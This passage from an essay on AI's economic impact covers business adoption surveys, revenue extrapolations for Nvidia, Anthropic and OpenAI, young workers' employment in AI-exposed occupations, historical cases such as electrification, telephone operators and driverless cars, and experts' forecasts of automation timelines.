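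A firm that removes human review may also discover that this was a mistake only after something breaks. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated changes had caused outages at the engineer's company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

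## Adoption, revenue and employment so far

Outside software firms, economists must rely on coarser records. Government surveys show how many firms use AI at all, company accounts show how much customers pay for it, and payrolls show how many people still work in the occupations where AI is most useful.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of businesses were using AI in some part of their work in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The share rose by about 0.4 percentage points a month until early May and about one point a month afterwards.

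Longer comparisons are difficult because the Bureau has changed the question. It used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", and by that measure adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The second change made little difference. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next.

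Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's averages of recent surveys, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys businesses with at least ten employees every year. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania.

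Other sources give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately at very large organisations. Ramp counts any customer that paid for an AI product during the month, but its records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software (*Which businesses are using AI technology?*, St. Louis Fed, 2026).

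Surveys of individuals find more use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably used tools their employers hadn't bought or didn't know about.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI | 2025 | 20% |
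| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals in the US who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

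*Adoption of AI in five sources.*

Firms and workers that use AI may not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They reported that 69% of their firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

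The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to showing how much of a job involves AI. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to the US government's list of tasks in each occupation. In the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. When Anthropic combined the data from its reports in January 2026, the 36% figure rose to 49%.

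Combining reports can only raise these figures, because a task stays on the list once it has appeared in enough conversations. The index also doesn't show how many people in an occupation use Claude. In its data, a student asking for help with a contract looks much like a lawyer, and heavy use by one person looks the same as widespread use across a profession. Even so, there were very few occupations in which AI was involved in most of the work.

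US businesses have recently predicted their own AI adoption fairly accurately. In late 2025, a little over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Their forecast was too high in 2023, when they expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%.

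### Erdil's revenue calculation

A firm counts as one adopter whether it spends $20 a month on AI or $20 million. Revenue reflects the difference, and Erdil considers it the most reliable trend to extrapolate. His April 2025 calculation starts with an estimate that remote jobs pay $20 trillion a year worldwide. Remote jobs in the US pay about $7.4 trillion, and the US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

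He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that build or run AI, and it publishes its accounts every quarter. In early 2025 its revenue was about $160 billion a year, so it would have to double about seven more times. If it kept doubling about once a year, as the longer trend suggested, it would get there in 2032 or 2033.

But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

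Erdil expected something between the two. Growth this fast usually slows down, as it did in the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. In the quarter-century since, it has doubled at most twice more after inflation. He also noted that AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip or its equivalent. This figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release, even as models improved, so revenue had risen only because companies bought more chips. But he thought the linear trend was far too pessimistic, because he expected broad automation to pay for more chips.

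In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, whereas under linear growth it would fall by half. If the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before, and seven doublings take about 26 years. This simple calculation gives 2051, a little later than his median of about 2045.

### The same calculation in late 2026

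Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or $463 billion a year. That was 103% more than a year earlier, up from 62% growth in the year to October 2025. At the latest pace, annual revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, after another 5.4 doublings.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue | Starting in early 2025 | Starting in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
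| Keeps growing at the same rate | 2032–2033 | Early 2032 |
| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | About 2051 | About 2040 |
| Rises by the same amount every year | About 2270 | About 2110 |

*Year in which Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion.*

So far, Nvidia's revenue has followed the fastest of Erdil's three paths. If it had kept rising by $20 billion a quarter, it would have gone from $228 billion a year in October 2025 to $308 billion in October 2026, about a third less than the actual figure. The slowdown he predicted has not started, though he never said it had to begin this soon, and it may be close. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one. Growing by 12% every quarter would delay the $20 trillion mark to the end of 2034.

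Revenue from the models has grown even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's growth alone would overstate the growth of the two companies combined, because some of it came from overtaking OpenAI.

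The latest revenue figures are $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and $50 billion for OpenAI. Their combined $131 billion would reach $20 trillion in mid-2031 if it tripled every year, or in early 2034 if it doubled every year.

Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but rose only from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter.

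You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary surge in revenue growth by becoming good enough for wide use in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after it released ChatGPT, but only threefold in 2024. Whether growth now slows in the same way depends on how many more kinds of work AI will soon be good enough to do.

### What revenue measures badly

OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the accounting method. When a customer buys $100 of Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. The higher figure came from an attempt to calculate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

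Nvidia's revenue has a different weakness as an indicator, because companies buy chips for work they hope to sell later. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That total is 11 times its annual revenue run rate. If customers want less AI than Anthropic expects, Nvidia's sales could fall even while models improve.

More fundamentally, the price of automated work may have little to do with the wage it replaces. If AI did a bookkeeper's $50,000 job and competition drove the price down to $500, the job would be fully automated but would add only $500 to the AI industry's revenue. AI could then do all remote work without the industry ever earning $20 trillion. Revenue also includes payments for things nobody used to hire a worker for, such as a teenager's chatbot subscription. Revenue is therefore better evidence of how fast people's use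 of AI is growing than of how much work remains to be automated.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed study of employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It covers a fixed group of US firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then compared employment across the groups for workers of the same age.

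From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was up from 15% in July 2025. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals.

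Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

They don't claim that AI caused the gap, and Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, argued that it probably didn't. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations that need similar education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. The declines are also steepest in occupations where the Anthropic Economic Index shows people handing whole tasks to Claude rather than working on them with it, which is hard to explain without AI.

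Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Among experienced workers, employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Language models learn from text, so one would expect this pattern if AI were part of the cause.

The study accounts for a general slump by comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones in the same years. It can't rule out that something other than AI hit office jobs in particular, such as overhiring during the pandemic. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, note that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022.

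### What firms report, and productivity

Few firms think AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Tabarrok observes that the answers were much the same two years earlier. Only about 18% of businesses were using AI, so those reporting an effect could be almost a quarter of users. Managers who decide not to replace a departing employee may also not think of this as an effect of AI.

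Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Under either forecast, AI's effect would be modest until about 2029.

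Spending on AI is still too small to make large economy-wide gains likely. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, which is less than 0.2% of world output. If every dollar spent on AI produced three dollars of extra output, world output would be only about half a percent higher, and that gain would be spread over several years in which output changed for many other reasons.

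### Why small effects fit both forecasts

Suppose AI does 1% of knowledge work in two countries. In the first, the share rises by one percentage point every year, and in the second it doubles every year. After one year, AI does 2% of the work in both. After two years, it does 3% in the first and 4% in the second, a difference that ordinary changes in hiring could easily hide. After six years, the shares are 7% and 64%. Both gradualists and their opponents should therefore expect small effects in 2026.

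Employment would respond slowly even to a sudden change in what AI can do. Suppose the bookkeeping company has 40 engineers, four of whom leave each year, and a new model makes half of them unnecessary. If the company stops hiring but lays no one off, it will take five years to reach 20. Economists would see a steady decline of four engineers a year and might conclude that the technology was improving gradually.

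The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to whether the economy is on a gradual or an abrupt path. Revenue should be the first measure to differ between the two, since customers can double their use of a model without hiring or dismissing anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn about $390 billion a year by late 2027 if their revenue tripled again, but about $200 billion if growth fell to 50%. A chip shortage could hold sales down on either path, so low revenue would be weaker evidence of a gradual path than high revenue would be of an abrupt one.

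Hiring should change next. If the gap for young workers keeps widening by four points a year, it will reach about 23% in mid-2027. If automation is abrupt, a similar gap should open among workers in their thirties and forties, and firms should start dismissing people as well as hiring fewer. Productivity statistics would probably change last, because firms need time to reorganise and statisticians revise their first estimates.

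None of these series would give much warning of an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. A company that kept its best models for its own research would have no sales from them, and moving chips from customers to research could even slow its revenue growth. In August, Lifland and colleagues did use revenue as one of three ways to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, and all three gave similar dates. But the revenue method assumes that customers' spending keeps rising in step with what the models can do inside the company.

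## What past technologies suggest

American factory owners first drove machines with electric motors in the early 1880s, and for more than thirty years manufacturing productivity grew no faster than before. In the 1920s, output per hour of work rose by 72%. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Many people who expect AI to change work slowly now compare it to electrification too.

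Economists class electricity, steam power and computing as general-purpose technologies. Such technologies can improve a great deal, are useful in most industries, and become more valuable as people invent other things to use with them.

### Motors in old factories

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. It turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the plant. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, although the work might have flowed better in another order.

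At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually they put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings with lighter walls, and alter one department without shutting down the others.

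In 1889, electric motors provided about 0.3% of the power that drove factory machinery. Steam still provided around 80% at the turn of the century. The share from electric motors passed 50% around 1919 and reached 78% in 1929.

| Decade | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | +72% | +52% |

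*Change in US manufacturing productivity, calculated from the economist John Kendrick's estimates, which Devine reprints.*

Electricity already drove half of American factory machinery before productivity growth picked up. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them wasn't profitable. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants designed around electric motors. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

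Reorganisation explains only part of the delay, however. Electricity from the regional utilities did not become much cheaper until 1914 to 1917, so many factory owners had good reason to wait whatever their buildings were like. Electricity also explains only part of the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% in a decade relative to other prices. Firms hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because the changes in electricity and labour happened together.

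### Steam, and whether the delays are getting shorter

Steam took about twice as long as electricity to have its main effect on productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts the delay at about 80 years from James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, and about 40 years for electricity. British steam engines did not match water wheels as a source of power until 1830. As late as 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

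Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines weren't good enough. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took five pounds in a high-pressure engine of the mid-19th century and two pounds in an engine of the early 20th. Until engineers could build safe high-pressure boilers, water power was often cheaper. Steam therefore better fits Erdil's view that the technology itself still lacks something. It offers little support for the view that firms are slow to use a technology that already works.

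Computing acted faster than steam. Crafts calculates that computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period he studied. Economists at the time were complaining that they couldn't see computing's effects.

Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They estimated the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention until a country starts to use it. Few countries recorded when they started, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later figures. Use of a new technology typically grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started later than one where growth has already levelled off.

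The average lag between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it was 47 years, and the median was 35. Lags shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers. But the method often fails. For almost a third of the country-technology pairs, it implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn excluded those results.

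*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, has since extended the work to 31 technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years, with much shorter lags for digital technologies.

| Technology | Starting date | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
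| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

*Average time from invention to adoption across countries, for nine of the 31 technologies.*

Some of the decline in lags comes from the choice of starting dates. For electric cars, Fink and colleagues start from a General Motors prototype that the public couldn't buy. For 4G, they start from the first commercial service, after the research was over. Their figures for mobile networks also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The internet and personal computers are better evidence that lags have shortened.

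The trend toward shorter adoption lags can't predict the lag for AI. If lags kept falling at Comin and Hobijn's rate from the internet's six-year lag, they would reach zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s. A short lag also means only that people in a country have started using a technology. Even after developing countries adopt the average technology, they use it about half as intensively as rich ones.

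### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves through mechanical switches. AT&T converted its network to dial one exchange at a time.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses newspapers and company archives to date when machines replaced operators for local telephone calls in hundreds of cities. Engineers completed each changeover in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboard and connecting the machines. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators in the city then fell by 50% to 80%. But across the country, the change took almost 60 years. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had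 dials, and by 1940, 60% did. Operators on Santa Catalina Island, off California, connected AT&T's last manual local calls in 1978.

Ten years after losing their jobs, the operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Overall employment didn't fall among younger women who might have become operators, many of whom became typists, secretaries or restaurant staff instead. Cities recovered less well if they depended heavily on manufacturing or made the change during the Great Depression.

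The delay before 1919 was also long. Almon Strowger invented the mechanical switch in 1889, so full automation took 89 years. Feigenbaum and Gross examine why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). In AT&T's early trials, the machines were no better or cheaper than people, and they did not match operators' speed and accuracy until the 1910s.

AT&T then had to change much of its business, because operators did far more than connect calls. They timed the calls for billing, helped lost callers and dealt with emergencies. The company needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, but the dial had only numbers until an engineer thought of printing letters beside them. Preparing a single exchange took two to three years.

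AT&T automated small-town telephone exchanges last because they gained least from the machines. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections between pairs of them, while one with 500 has about 125,000. Operators could handle a small exchange cheaply, so AT&T waited for the equipment to improve or the town to grow.

The case shows that a job can disappear overnight in each place while national statistics change smoothly. With AI, the statistics might change more abruptly, because a new model reaches every customer on the day of its release, whereas AT&T had to rewire each exchange. Each customer would still have to adapt its own operations, as AT&T did with billing and directories, but all customers could start at the same time.

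### Bank tellers

Cash machines are the standard example of automation that left employment largely intact. James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) reports that the average urban bank branch in the US went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, because machines handed out most of the cash. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. At those averages, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with 1,859, so the new branches replaced most of the lost jobs. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services and looking after customers.

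Deregulation also helped, since American states had long restricted where banks could open branches. Without it, the same machines might have eliminated many more jobs.

Teller employment later fell anyway, from more than half a million in the US in 2010 to about 350,000 by the early 2020s, as customers started to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had automated one of a teller's tasks, while phones removed much of the reason for having a branch. In 2005, an economist with more than thirty years of evidence could have concluded that automation was no threat to tellers. Similarly, the continued employment of engineers who now review AI's code is weak evidence of how a different kind of product would affect their jobs.

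### Driverless cars

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who later led AI development for Tesla's self-driving programme, has said that he rode in one in about 2014 and that it drove perfectly. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not offer the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat until October 2020, in Phoenix.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving cars had been delayed because each further "nine" of reliability took about as much work as the one before. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A good demonstration may need only the first, and he estimated that Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there.

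How long a job takes to automate therefore depends heavily on how many nines it needs. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, or roughly one for every eight million ten-mile trips. Matching that safety record takes almost seven nines per trip. Karpathy's rule is roughly equivalent to assuming that the log-odds of success rise at a steady rate, as in the success-length curves. If they rise by 1.88 a year, the fastest pace calculated from METR's data, going from one nine to three would take about two and a half years, and going from one to seven would take about seven and a half.

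Mistakes in much office work are easier to fix than mistakes in driving. If an AI imports a bank statement wrongly, someone can correct it the next day. Karpathy still thinks the comparison with driving applies to important software, where one mistake could expose millions of people's personal records. If so, an AI company might automate a great deal of code quickly and still need people for the parts where a failure is dangerous or hard to undo.

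Once Waymo's cars were reliable enough, its service grew fast. It went from about 10,000 public rides a week in May 2023 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every six months. That was still less than 0.2% of Uber's volume, which was more than 35 million rides and deliveries a day at the end of 2025. Each new city requires cars, depots and permission, and a serious accident can end a business. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a year later.

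### Sudden jumps

The cases so far concern how technologies spread, but AI Impacts studied whether the technologies themselves improved in sudden jumps. For each advance, it calculated how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by ten metres a year and the next bridge beat it by 1,000 metres, that would be a jump of 100 years.

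AI Impacts examined nearly 40 trends and by 2020 had found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. Three were unusually large structures: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern and New York's George Washington Bridge. Four were faster ways to get something across the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile. The others were the Paris Gun of 1918, which fired shells higher than anything before it, nuclear weapons, and a material that conducted electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier such materials.

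Builders can make a record-breaking ship or bridge by spending more. Most of the other jumps came from a new physical principle, such as sending a message by wire instead of by ship. Neither kind of jump is much like automating office work. Large jumps also didn't always matter in practice. The 1858 transatlantic cable failed within weeks, and the Great Eastern lost money as a passenger ship. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibres from seeds, was closer to ordinary automation, and its jump equalled only about 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate.

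The count of ten events in about 40 trends probably overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked partly where people already suspected them. But measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can also miss changes that most people would call abrupt. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's success in 2012 amounted to less than ten years of earlier progress in image recognition, because error rates had already been falling quickly in the two previous years of the competition. METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold each year, so a ten-year jump would have to make them ten billion times longer. AI could take over most knowledge work within a year without a jump that large.

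### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for slow change on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI has to go through the same stages as other technologies, and they use factory electrification as an example of how long the last stage, adaptation, can take. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

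"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

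Software developers are harder to fit into this account because they adopted AI so quickly. In their 2026 essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the work around the code. Their argument therefore depends less on slow adoption than it did a year earlier, and more on how jobs change after adoption.

One reply is that software needs no new factories. An American manufacturer in 1910 had to abandon a usable building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a firm can try an AI model in an afternoon and cancel its subscription a month later. Some earlier technologies also spread quickly because they fitted into existing work. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant much like the old kind, and vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors adopted without significantly changing how they practised.

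The reply is right about buildings, although AI companies still need data centres and chips. It is weaker on reorganisation. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied have added coding agents to a process designed for something else, much as early factory owners did with motors, and unfinished work now waits for review. But a firm can change its review rules far more cheaply than it can replace a factory. Electrification is therefore good evidence that AI's full effect will lag adoption, but not that the lag will last decades.

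Another reply is that a capable enough AI could help install itself. In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that AI able to do everything a human employee does would spread very quickly. It could read a company's messages and documents within minutes, and whatever one copy learned, the others would know too. In his view, people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models aren't capable enough. The AI Futures Project wrote in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many doctors and lawyers already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

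AI could have sped up parts of AT&T's switch from operators to dial telephones. An AI engineer could have redesigned the billing, compiled the new directories and answered confused callers' questions, and it might have thought of the lettered dial years earlier. But it couldn't have granted regulatory approval, and some callers resented doing the operator's job however well the company explained it. If AI does most of the redesign, the remaining delays will come mainly from physical equipment, legal permission and people's willingness to trust the result. These delays vary widely between jobs, and a hospital faces nearly all of them while a start-up with ten employees faces few.

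### Choosing cases after the fact

These examples are not a random sample of past technologies. Economists call something a general-purpose technology after it has transformed the economy, and David and Wright worry that the list has grown too long to be useful. Comin and Hobijn could study only technologies successful enough for many countries to keep records of them. People can cite the dynamo to argue for slow change or antibiotics to argue for fast change, but no one has a full list of past technologies that would show which is more typical.

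The choice of starting date matters as much as the choice of case. Dial telephones took 89 years to replace operators, counting from Strowger's invention, but only 21 years to make up 60% of AT&T's telephones, counting from the Norfolk installation. If AI follows electricity and has its main effect after 40 years, that effect was due in 1998 counting from the perceptron, an early neural network of 1958, but is due in 2062 counting from ChatGPT.

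In 1990, David implied that computers would eventually raise productivity growth as electricity had, and American productivity did grow faster from about 1995. But his comparison was a poor guide to how long the surge would last. The acceleration faded after roughly ten years, whereas David and Wright trace a period of high growth that began with electrification and lasted into the 1970s.

History is least informative about the AI Futures Project's forecast. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the research, so the pace of improvement depended on how many researchers a company could hire. None of the technologies in these studies could take over that research, so their delays can't show how fast AI would improve if it did.

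## Forecasts and how they have changed

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues when machines would be able to do people's work. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116.

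Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions included an instruction to consider only what would be feasible. Taken literally, the two events are almost the same, since if machines do every task in an occupation better than people, there is nothing left in it for a person to do. Some respondents may have thought, like Erdil, that a job is much more than its tasks. The survey had no question about this, so it is weak evidence for that view.

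The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. No similar questions came before the one about tasks. Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. Answers averaged 17 years away when AI Impacts asked in what year the chance that AI could do all tasks would reach 50%, but implied 34 years when it asked for the chance by certain years.

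The more distant forecasts are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers thought AI would more likely than not be able to do all but six of 39 specific tasks within ten years. One of those six was proving publishable mathematical theorems, which AI did within three years.

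The median respondent thought AI was unlikely to go quickly from being able to do every task to being vastly better than people at all professions, giving this a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years.

### Four, 13 and 40 years

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil debated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median forecasts in *AI Timelines* (2023) were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

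Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much training compute such an AI would need and when developers would have it. Kokotajlo thought it would need less than Cotra did, because models could learn mostly from short tasks with a little practice on long ones. He expected developers to succeed while they could still get more compute by spending more on available chips. Cotra thought they would more likely succeed later, when getting more compute would require expanding the chip industry. She had also noticed that the good products she had pictured for 2021 didn't arrive until 2023.

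Much of the 27-year gap between Erdil and Cotra came from how far each trusted this kind of compute model. Erdil gave a 50% chance that it included most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to such an AI and expected a much longer wait.

In April 2025, Erdil forecast a date of about 2045, which is 18 years earlier than his first forecast and for a slightly harder milestone. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later during 2025 and then earlier again.

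Cotra has made forecasts that are easier to check. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After a new model reached roughly 12 hours in February, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it can't show which forecast was better. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

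### Economists and forecasters in 2026

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance that the world of 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks, writes high-quality novels and manages complex business roles, and robots do basic housework. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. That leaves 39% for something slower than either.

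The coding part of the moderate scenario may arrive years early. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to 40, or five working days, by about January 2027, though only at a 50% success rate. This projection doesn't cover the scenario's novels or robots.

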